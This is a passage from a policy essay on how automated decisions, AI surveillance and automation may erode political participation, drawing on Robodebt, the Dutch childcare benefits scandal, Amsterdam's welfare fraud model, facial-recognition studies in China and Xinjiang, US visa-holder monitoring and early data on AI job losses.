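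They also propose limits on AI's influence, including required human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue to support human participation. Such limits could protect people before anyone has proved that a threshold is near, whereas the monitoring Kasirzadeh proposes depends on knowing which signs of strain are dangerous. But the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also make the limits hard to maintain.

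Some remedies make sense on all four views. The clerk would benefit from being able to appeal to an official with the time and authority to overrule the model, whether or not her loss was existential. The views differ on expensive measures. Slowing automation across a whole economy might sacrifice a great deal of growth. Someone who expected humanity to lose its influence permanently could accept almost any such loss of growth. Someone who considered the clerk's loss grave but not existential would also ask what that growth could have paid for, including hospitals and her own benefits.

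## Do automated decisions reduce political participation?

A right of appeal helps only people who think appealing is worthwhile, and critics fear that automated decision-making could slowly persuade claimants that it isn't. In the sequence they describe, a system flags someone as a possible cheat, and that person has to spend time, money and nerve proving their innocence. Whether or not they succeed, they come to distrust the agency and then government in general, and eventually they stop appealing, complaining or voting.

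Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands document the early part of this chain in detail. Most of the evidence that people then withdraw from politics comes from older research on programmes where human officials made the decisions.

### Robodebt

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed that it had overpaid benefits to hundreds of thousands of people. A compliance team at the Department of Human Services came up with the idea in 2014, and the government included it in the 2015–16 budget to save money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated what followed, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out its findings chapter by chapter.

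A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only the annual earnings that employers reported. When the annual figure did not match what a recipient had declared, the system could divide it equally among the fortnights of the year, as if the person's earnings had never varied. The calculation was simple arithmetic with a fixed rule and used no machine learning.

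Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and lives on benefit for the other 13. He correctly declares that he earned nothing while on benefit. Averaging gives a different picture:

(13 × A$1,300) ÷ 26 = A$650 a fortnight

He now appears to have hidden A$650 of earnings in every fortnight he received the benefit. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The apparent overpayment is 0.5 × (650 − 150) = A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in total, although he owes nothing.

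Averaging would have given the right answer for a colleague who actually earned A$650 every fortnight. The two men have the same annual total, so they cannot be distinguished from tax data. The method therefore fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. According to an expert report for the commission, described by Austaxpolicy, students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

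The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff worked out by hand. Lawyers at a second department advised that same year that the method might not be lawful. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of steady earnings. Robodebt dropped those safeguards and made recipients responsible for disproving the figure. Many could not understand the process, and the online system for responding worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. In one later phase, about 48% of the people who received an initial letter turned out to have no debt, but they had still had to deal with the accusation. Those who did not clear themselves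 could face private debt collectors working on commission and, from 2018, a ban on leaving the country.

People who appealed their debts could win. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled averaging unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling but kept using averaging against everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. A successful appeal therefore cancelled one person's debt without changing the rule. The commission recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by automation. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems as a whole, because individual appeals had not stopped the practice.

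Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, and in both cases it tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. By October its own lawyers had advised that it had no arguable defence against Amato, and in November it announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action began the same day. The scheme closed completely on 30 June 2020, about five years after it entered the budget.

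In that time the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme. The government had budgeted for savings of about A$4.8 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but the commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

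Repayment was slow. The government refunded or cancelled debts and distributed about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, which will go to about 125,000 registered claimants (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). Payments to people who choose an individual assessment will not start until mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

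### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, but a harsh law and the officials who enforced it caused much of the damage. The authority pays an allowance towards childcare. When legislators designed the system in 2005, they left out a clause that would have let officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet reasoned that the benefits office "should operate like a machine", as the House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) summarises it.

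Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they underpaid their share or made another error in their records, officials could demand the whole year's allowance back. A mother who received €12,000 and paid €200 too little would owe the full €12,000. If officials thought she had acted with malice or gross negligence, they would refuse her a personal repayment plan, and she would have to repay in 24 instalments of €500. Parents who could not keep up risked losing their cars or homes.

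Pressure to find fraud grew in 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses. A special team began stopping the allowances of whole groups of parents who used the same childcare organisation, before investigating them individually. Separately, a risk-classification model selected applications for staff to check. It learned from earlier applications that had proved correct or incorrect, and one of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority later found that this use of nationality was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

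The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared all childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Deleting the citizenship indicator might not have removed this disparity. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a seemingly neutral detail, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

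The model affected who was checked, while the law and the officials determined the consequences of a mistake. Under a more lenient law, a wrongly flagged parent might only have had to send in some receipts. Parents whom the special team targeted would have suffered even without the model. The 2020 inquiry cannot show how much each contributed to the harm, because profiling by nationality was outside its remit.

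The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's methods in August 2017, after investigating the treatment of 232 families, but the responsible minister at first thought this was an isolated case. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, until the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, ended it in October 2019. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters. By the time of a second parliamentary inquiry, its *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported tens of thousands. The government, which had promised each family at least €30,000, resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

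### What the inquiries establish

Both inquiries strongly support the claims about the burden of proof and the cost of appealing. The Dutch case is worse in one respect, because the courts accepted the harsh interpretation of the law. The 2020 inquiry concluded that "for years, parents never had a chance". A parent who gave up on appealing in 2015 may have been right that she would lose.

The evidence on trust is weaker. The Australian commission devoted part of a chapter to people's loss of faith in government, and the chair of the second Dutch inquiry said that "a government that does not see people loses trust". These conclusions are believable, but they rest largely on the testimony of people who suffered badly, and nobody had measured those people's trust beforehand. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, states that Robodebt made people less willing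 to deal with government services, but does not measure this effect.

Research on attitudes gives some support to the idea that automated decisions reduce political participation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that benefit recipients are more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than non-recipients expect, even when researchers pay the non-recipients for accurate guesses. This suggests that officials who have never claimed benefits may misjudge how claimants will react. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. These findings do not show what claimants do after an algorithm has decided against them.

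No published study appears to follow people after an algorithmic decision and compare their later voting or complaints with those of similar people who did not receive one. This is the largest gap in the evidence. Turnout would be a poor measure in Australia, where voting is compulsory, and it would miss some parents in the Dutch case who could not vote in national elections because they were not citizens. Complaints, appeals and new benefit claims would be more informative, and they count as political participation under Verba and Nie's broad definition.

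The inquiries record that some people protested rather than withdrew. The Australian department received so many complaints in late 2016 and early 2017 that its complaints system struggled to cope. Campaigners organised under the name #NotMyDebt, and recipients went to court. But inquiries mostly hear from people who are still willing to speak. Of the 433,000 people the scheme affected, 125,000 registered for the new settlement, which is fewer than a third. Some of the others may have been ineligible, missed the notice or thought the money wasn't worth the trouble, so the low number is only weak evidence that people had given up.

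Politicians made the clearest attempt to silence recipients. In 2017 the government used the media to attack its critics and singled out recipients who had complained. The commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage public discussion of the scheme's problems. This gave other recipients who saw it a good reason to keep quiet, regardless of how the department had calculated the debt.

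### Lessons from older programmes

Political scientists have studied for decades how people's dealings with a public programme affect their later political behaviour, an effect they call policy feedback. Most of this research predates AI.

In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss compared two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor families, mainly single mothers. Caseworkers had considerable power over these families and repeatedly reviewed their cases. Social Security Disability Insurance paid disabled people who had worked, under more standard rules and with much less supervision. Soss interviewed 25 recipients from each programme. The mothers on AFDC had often learned that speaking up was useless or risky, and they expected the same from the rest of government. Recipients of disability insurance were much more likely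 to think that officials would respond to them. In a 1992 national survey, AFDC recipients were less likely to vote than people in otherwise similar circumstances, while recipients of disability insurance were not.

People who choose or qualify for one programme may differ from those in the other in ways a survey does not capture. However, Soss found that AFDC mothers who also took part in Head Start, a preschool programme that involves parents in its decisions, had a more positive view of political action. This is hard to explain if poverty alone had made AFDC mothers withdraw from politics.

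The comparison also counts against the simple claim that impersonal decisions reduce political participation. The programme that gave officials more discretion did more political harm than the one with more impersonal rules. Claimants seem to react to suspicion and arbitrary treatment, which automation can reduce or increase. Robodebt was impersonal but still subjected claimants to intense suspicion. A system that calculated every benefit correctly and asked few questions might leave its users as politically active as Soss's disability recipients.

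Research on policing has found larger effects. In *Political Consequences of the Carceral State* (2010), Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman used national surveys of young Americans and urban families. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, they found that people whom the police had stopped and questioned were about 8% less likely to vote, people who had been arrested were 16% less likely, and people who had spent more than a year in prison were 26% less likely. We would expect this steady increase if the chain holds, but it could also arise if the people who get into the most trouble were already the least inclined to vote.

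Ariel White addressed that problem in *Misdemeanor Disenfranchisement?* (2019) by studying a Texas court system that assigned cases to courtrooms at random. Some courtrooms were harsher than others, so similar defendants received different sentences by chance. A short jail sentence reduced Black defendants' turnout at the next election by about 13 percentage points and had no detectable effect on white defendants' turnout. This is much better evidence that an encounter with the state can cause people to stop voting, and that one group can react far more strongly than another. But going to jail is much more severe than receiving a letter about a benefit claim, so the figure should not be applied to automated decisions.

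*Staying out of Sight?* (Lerman and Weaver, 2014), a study closer to the subject, compares police stops in New York neighbourhoods with calls to 311, the city government's line for non-emergency complaints and services. Neighbourhoods with more stops made more calls. But residents called less where more of the stops involved searches or force, especially if the stops did not lead to arrests. Residents seem to have responded to how the police behaved as well as to how many people they stopped. Whether possible camera surveillance also discourages people from speaking up is a separate question, because it requires no contact with an officer.

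Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan explain how ordinary paperwork could have similar effects. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), they divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. A Robodebt recipient had to find out what averaging was, collect payslips and live with the accusation. These burdens are hardest on people with the least time, money or health, so the same rule can still drive some groups away more than others. Herd and Moynihan also stress that politicians sometimes create burdens deliberately, to limit a programme without openly cutting it.

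The research makes it likely that wrongful automated accusations reduce some people's political participation, but the size of the effect is unknown. The London payroll clerk might react very little, because having an official review her claim before paying it is milder than having to repay a year's allowance.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

If wrongful suspicion is the problem, better models might reduce it. Amsterdam made a serious attempt with Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports analysed the code and had the city run tests on its data. Amsterdam had built tests for bias from the start and handed over its documents as soon as the journalists asked. Rotterdam, by contrast, had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately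 flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

The model used 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity. It gave each application a risk score, and applications above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city had trained it on past investigations. In an early test it treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group it treated worse depended on the definition of fairness:

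| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on every measure except the last. The conflict arises because the two groups had different rates of recorded problems. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group with no recorded problem, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. When these shares differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every definition at once, and improving it on one usually makes it worse on another. The difference itself is also open to question, because the city admitted that officials' judgements about what deserved investigation were partly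 subjective.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly on each group. The city changed the weight that the model gave to past cases from people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and most of the gap disappeared in tests. When the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The city abandoned the project that November.

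One failed pilot does not prove that a fair model is impossible. More than half of the cases in the training data counted as worth investigating, compared with about 7% of people under the city's usual process, and a higher cut-off would have prevented some of the excess flagging. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In a 2026 interview with Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, partly because people can only really establish it after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

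If Amsterdam's model had treated groups fairly, wrongful suspicion would not have concentrated on migrants or women. That matters a great deal if the concern is that a particular group will lose its influence. But inspectors would still have visited some innocent applicants at home, so Amsterdam's original aim of investigating fewer people was at least as relevant to participation as its aim of choosing them fairly.

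A cut-off like Amsterdam's would also let researchers test whether being investigated because of a score reduces political participation. Applicants who score 0.55 and 0.57 are probably very similar, yet only those at 0.57 face investigation. If they later appealed, complained or voted less than those at 0.55, the investigation would be the likely reason. Three months of applications in one city might be too few to detect a difference, but national agencies score far more people.

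### Human bias and automatic help

Human officials also discriminate. Under Amsterdam's old process, staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, although they were slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. In the Netherlands, a special team of human officials stopped parents' allowances in groups. An auditor can at least examine a model's scores, whereas a caseworker may not know why an applicant seems suspicious. Showing that automation reduces participation requires comparing it with the officials it replaces, and AFDC shows how damaging such officials can be.

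Automation adds scale and uniformity. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people on one caseload, and a claimant may get a fairer hearing from another caseworker. Robodebt applied the same mistake across Australia and let the department pursue many more discrepancies than its staff could have examined by hand.

Automated decisions can also remove burdens on the same scale. In February 2008 Wisconsin expanded public health insurance and used its existing records to enrol eligible parents and children whose relatives were already in the programme. *Wisconsin's Experience with Medicaid Auto-Enrollment* (DeLeire and colleagues, 2012) found that this brought in more than 44,000 people, over 60% of that month's new enrolments. None of them had to fill in an application. The state found people who were missing out by using the same kind of information that Australia used to accuse people.

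Receiving help can increase participation as well. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to decide which uninsured low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme, so the winners and losers were otherwise alike. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein, in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (2019), found that gaining insurance raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7%. They detected no increase in the 2010 midterms.

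That fading matters because the argument about disempowerment requires a lasting loss. If the political effects of good treatment can disappear within two years, the effects of a false accusation might also fade. They might last longer for someone who spent years repaying a debt they never owed, or who faces the same system every time they need help. Researchers would have to follow claimants over several elections to find out.

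## Does AI surveillance silence particular groups?

Surveillance can change people's behaviour without any official speaking to them. The London payroll clerk might stay away from the next march even though the police cameras found no match for her face. Governments can also use such cameras to identify and punish protesters, or to stop a protest before it forms.

In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that facial recognition had helped Russian police arrest hundreds of protesters. The police later used cameras in the Moscow metro to detain known activists before they could reach a protest.

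AI surveillance that works too poorly to get the right people arrested can still have a chilling effect if people believe it works. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) notes that governments often exaggerate what their surveillance can do. Chinese police, for example, wore smart glasses with facial recognition that could identify a person only after they had stood still for several seconds. Some Chinese cities displayed jaywalkers' faces on billboards in a way that seemed automatic, but people had picked the faces out of photographs.

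### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the main quantitative study of whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as threats of a boycott) in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

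They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

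It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy more where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, and the police cannot control it. The researchers used 18 weather measurements, along with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict local unrest. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model is:

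unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × earlier purchases) + other factors

If *b* is negative, facial recognition weakens the effect of the weather on unrest. The estimates were 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *b*. A one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with average purchases, but by 0.69 where purchases were one standard deviation above average. The table compares this with two other kinds of purchase.

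| What the local government had bought | Effect of weather with average purchases | Effect with purchases one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for public security | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Facial recognition for public security, together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Facial recognition reduced the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by more than half when combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. The small difference in the last row is not statistically significant, which is evidence against the idea that governments keen on new technology simply have calmer populations.

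The estimate of a quarter narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the model, but meets it when the model accounts for population. A more serious problem is that prefectures chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those that bought more might also have recruited more informers or threatened more organisers. Beraja and colleagues found that neither police hiring nor local politicians' career incentives explained the result, but they could not check every form of repression.

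The study also cannot show that any particular group fell silent. GDELT counts each protest as one event, whether it is a factory strike or a religious minority's demonstration. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40% of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, where the authorities target one group most openly. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

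The results also don't show whether unrest fell because of arrests, prevention or fear. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) suggests that arrests were part of the reason. It found that Chinese counties arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after adopting an earlier generation of digital surveillance. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. If so, surveillance can reduce the influence even of people who never planned to protest.

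Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards the automated police that would not need human consent. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than expected and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Groups in other countries may therefore face tools that Chinese police departments paid to develop.

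### The police app in Xinjiang

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Police there used a phone app to connect to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that pools data about residents and flags people it classes as potentially threatening. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the app between January 2018 and February 2019, with help from a Berlin security company, to find out what officers using it were instructed to look for.

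The platform drew on facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, police checkpoints, bank records and visits to people's homes, according to SecurityWeek. Officers used the app to add details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour.

Much of the behaviour it flagged was ordinary. Human Rights Watch found that a person could attract attention by using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to someone else or leaving their home area without permission. The app also listed 36 types of people for officers to examine, including those who rarely socialised with their neighbours, had stopped using a smartphone or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

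Officers then investigated the people the system had flagged, and the authorities detained some of them in political education camps. Experts cited by the United Nations estimated that the camps held as many as one million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch estimates that 13 million Turkic Muslims live under the wider crackdown.

Uyghurs could not stay safe just by avoiding politics. The authorities treated people as suspicious for giving up a smartphone to escape monitoring, or for raising money with neighbours, the kind of communal activity that Verba and Nie count as political participation. This is the clearest case of a social group losing its public voice while automated surveillance helped the authorities choose whom to investigate.

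This case is less useful for judging the effect of surveillance alone. The analysis of the app shows which behaviour the authorities considered suspicious, but not how many people they detained because the software flagged them. Mass detention would probably have silenced most people even if officers had chosen whom to detain from paper files. The software added the ability to sort through millions of people, including many who had never said anything political.

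### People who were never punished

In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, an online surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tested whether the news made people more cautious about what they read. It counted views over 32 months of English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords from a list used by the US Department of Homeland Security.

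Average monthly views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by 526,614, or about 19.5%, after the Snowden revelations, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) describes a drop of nearly 30%. Views stayed low for the remaining 14 months of the study. They fell more for the articles that survey respondents considered most sensitive, and much less for a comparison group of articles about US security forces, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*.

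The timing and the comparison group make a chilling effect plausible. But news affects what people look up, and the Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the disclosures, may have temporarily increased interest in terrorism. Penney did not know who the readers were or where they lived, and only 43% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, according to Strategic Study India (2016). If Muslim readers had reacted much more strongly than others, the totals would not have shown it. People can also avoid an article about a terrorist group and still vote, march and complain to officials.

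Interviews give a better idea of how surveillance affects politics. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All the interviewees were opposition politicians, human rights defenders, journalists or civil society leaders who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Uganda's government had used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei in a crackdown after anti-government protests, according to a Quartz article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

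Many interviewees censored themselves. A Ugandan who used to criticise the government plainly on television said, "now I have to talk in parables". Others avoided people they thought the state was watching, or found that old acquaintances now avoided them.

The loss of trust did the most harm to collective action. Activists suspected one another of being informers, and some no longer dared to organise by phone. One Zimbabwean activist had replaced big demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends, because a stranger might leak the plan and let the police stop it. The activist was still protesting, but surveillance had therefore reduced the number of people who could take part.

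Murray and colleagues interviewed only people who were under surveillance or believed they were, and had no comparison group, so the results cannot show how common these reactions are. Every interviewee was working to hold the government to account, so the study probably missed people who had left politics altogether. Many interviewees feared torture or forced disappearance, and the surveillance combined digital monitoring with human informers. Murray and colleagues do not think the effect of any one technique can be separated from the rest, so the interviews are weak evidence about AI in particular.

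Milder surveillance may have similar effects. Murray and colleagues cite research on anti-fracking protests in the UK, where police filming discouraged local supporters from getting involved. Landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after the police contacted them. Neither reaction required AI, but facial recognition could make people more worried about appearing in police footage by making them much easier to identify.

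### Non-citizens in the United States

Since 2025, non-citizens in the United States have had a more specific reason to fear surveillance, because the government has tried to deport some of them for what they said. Most non-citizens cannot vote in American elections, so much of their political influence comes from speech, protest and union work.

Two courts have examined how the government chose its targets. In September 2025, after a nine-day trial, a federal court in Massachusetts found that officials had intended to chill pro-Palestinian speech by non-citizens. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted those findings and ruled in August 2026 that two provisions of immigration law are unconstitutional when the government uses them against protected speech. The student newspaper that brought the case said non-citizen writers were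 turning down assignments about the Middle East because they feared for their visas.

AI played little visible part in choosing these people. Officials reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hatred towards the United States, Israel and Jews. They wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. The arrests that followed were few but highly public, and senior politicians said openly that more people would lose their visas. The arrests and statements were probably enough to frighten many students who were not on any list.

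In a separate lawsuit, three trade unions, including the United Auto Workers (UAW), allege that the government uses AI to search non-citizens' social media for views it dislikes (UAW, *Supplemented Amended Complaint*, 2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought access to Tangles, which can find faces in an image, try to identify them, estimate the mood of a person's posts and add accounts to a watchlist. According to the complaint, another supplier, Zignal Labs, analyses over 8 billion social media posts a day. ICE officers can also identify people in the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of a face with government records.

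The contracts show which tools the government can use, but not how often it has used them to find dissenters. The complaint argues that the systems can process the online activity of every visa holder. Yet it also cites an article by Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. The article's title calls "continuous vetting" of all visa holders impossible, but adds that the threat alone chills speech. The complaint and the article may therefore both be right about the effect on people who cannot tell whether anyone is reading their posts.

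The unions say that non-citizen members have deleted accounts, given up leadership positions, and avoided protests and union elections. Some workers have decided not to join. If this is accurate, people are losing influence over their employers as well as the government.

The unions also surveyed their members. According to EFF, a digital rights group that represents the unions, over 60% of UAW respondents who knew about the monitoring said they had changed their behaviour online, as did over 30% of those in the Communications Workers of America. Among non-citizens, the figures were over 80% and over 40%.

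These percentages probably exaggerate how many members have changed their behaviour. UAW 2478 (2025), a union branch at the California Institute of Technology, asked members to complete what appears to be the same survey and told them it would help with a legal defence, so worried members had more reason to respond. The higher figures among non-citizens are more informative because citizens received the same appeal, but non-citizens who felt safe may have been especially likely to ignore it. A change in behaviour also covers anything from making an account private to abandoning politics.

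In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue over army surveillance merely because knowing about it discouraged them from speaking; they needed a more concrete injury. In March 2026, the government argued that the unions lacked standing (the right to bring the case), according to Law360. The unions point to lost members and to money they have had to redirect. On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to proceed (EFF, 2026), but he has not decided whether the allegations are true.

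In another case, researchers who study online platforms challenged a policy that the government had used to try to deport non-citizens who work on disinformation and content moderation. In July, Judge James Boasberg blocked the State Department from enforcing the policy until the case ends, according to Ars Technica (2026).

### Where watched groups kept protesting

Fear of surveillance does not reliably end protest. In 2019, hundreds of thousands of people protested in Hong Kong, a city full of cameras. Many wore masks, and some cut down lampposts that they suspected of containing facial-recognition cameras. The government banned masks at public gatherings that October, but the protests continued. They largely stopped in 2020, when pandemic rules limited gatherings and a national security law introduced sentences of up to life imprisonment. Surveillance helped the police find suspects, but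 people were willing to march under the cameras while the crowds were large and most expected not to be arrested.

Mainland China had even more surveillance in November 2022, when a fire killed at least ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many people blamed COVID-19 restrictions for trapping the victims, and crowds in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper. The government lifted most of the restrictions the following month, though it was also under pressure from the economy and the spread of the virus. Police later traced and detained some of the protesters.

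The protesters in Ürümqi appear to have been mostly Han Chinese, the country's majority, although many of the fire's victims were Uyghurs. Both groups lived in the same heavily monitored city, but Uyghurs had good reason to expect much harsher punishment after years of the authorities sending people to camps for far less than joining a protest. This comparison suggests that surveillance silences a group most effectively when its members expect the state to treat them worse than others. A city-wide count of protests would not show this difference between the groups.

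Independent courts can also make it safer for people to keep speaking. In Chicago, Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where residents reported sightings of ICE officers. She sued, alleging that the government had pressured Facebook into removing it. In May 2026 a judge ordered two federal departments to stop pressing Facebook and Apple to ban such groups and apps, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Justice Department can no longer pressure Facebook, Apple to remove ICE-sighting apps* (2026). But a favourable ruling may come too late for a student who has already left the country, and it does not guarantee that others will start speaking again.

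East Germany provides the best evidence on how long the effects can last. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers. Yet East Germans could still protest together after decades of surveillance, and their mass protests helped bring down the government. One reason is that many had hidden their discontent, so once some people marched safely, others discovered how many agreed with them.

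However, the damage to trust outlasted the Stasi. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring areas on either side of East German district borders, where the number of informers differed for administrative reasons. Areas with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. The Zimbabwean activists described the same loss of trust as the main obstacle to organising. Facial recognition might do less damage to trust than informers, because a camera gives people no reason to suspect their friends. Software that searches private messages or maps who knows whom could do more, since anyone's contacts might put them at risk.

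## Does replacing workers remove their political power?

East Germany's rulers spied on their citizens but also needed them to work. So many workers left for the West in the 1950s that the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest. A state that could staff its factories and army with machines would not need to stop people from leaving, and it might not need to listen to them.

That worry assumes that AI takes over a group's work, the group loses income and bargaining power, and the state then has less reason to listen to it. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to humanity, but it could also apply to a single occupation. Labour statistics from 2026 give some evidence that AI has begun to replace young office workers. Evidence about how states treat people they no longer need is less direct, and comes from the history of the vote, oil-producing countries and elections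 that followed earlier automation.

### Who is losing work

AI has not yet caused mass layoffs. Goldman Sachs expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The people most likely to have lost out are those firms would once have hired.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report on missing white-collar jobs by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom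 may explain part of the gap. Their estimate also assumes that office work would have kept growing at its old pace.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses payroll records to track the employment of millions of US workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) summarises their revision, which extends the data to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

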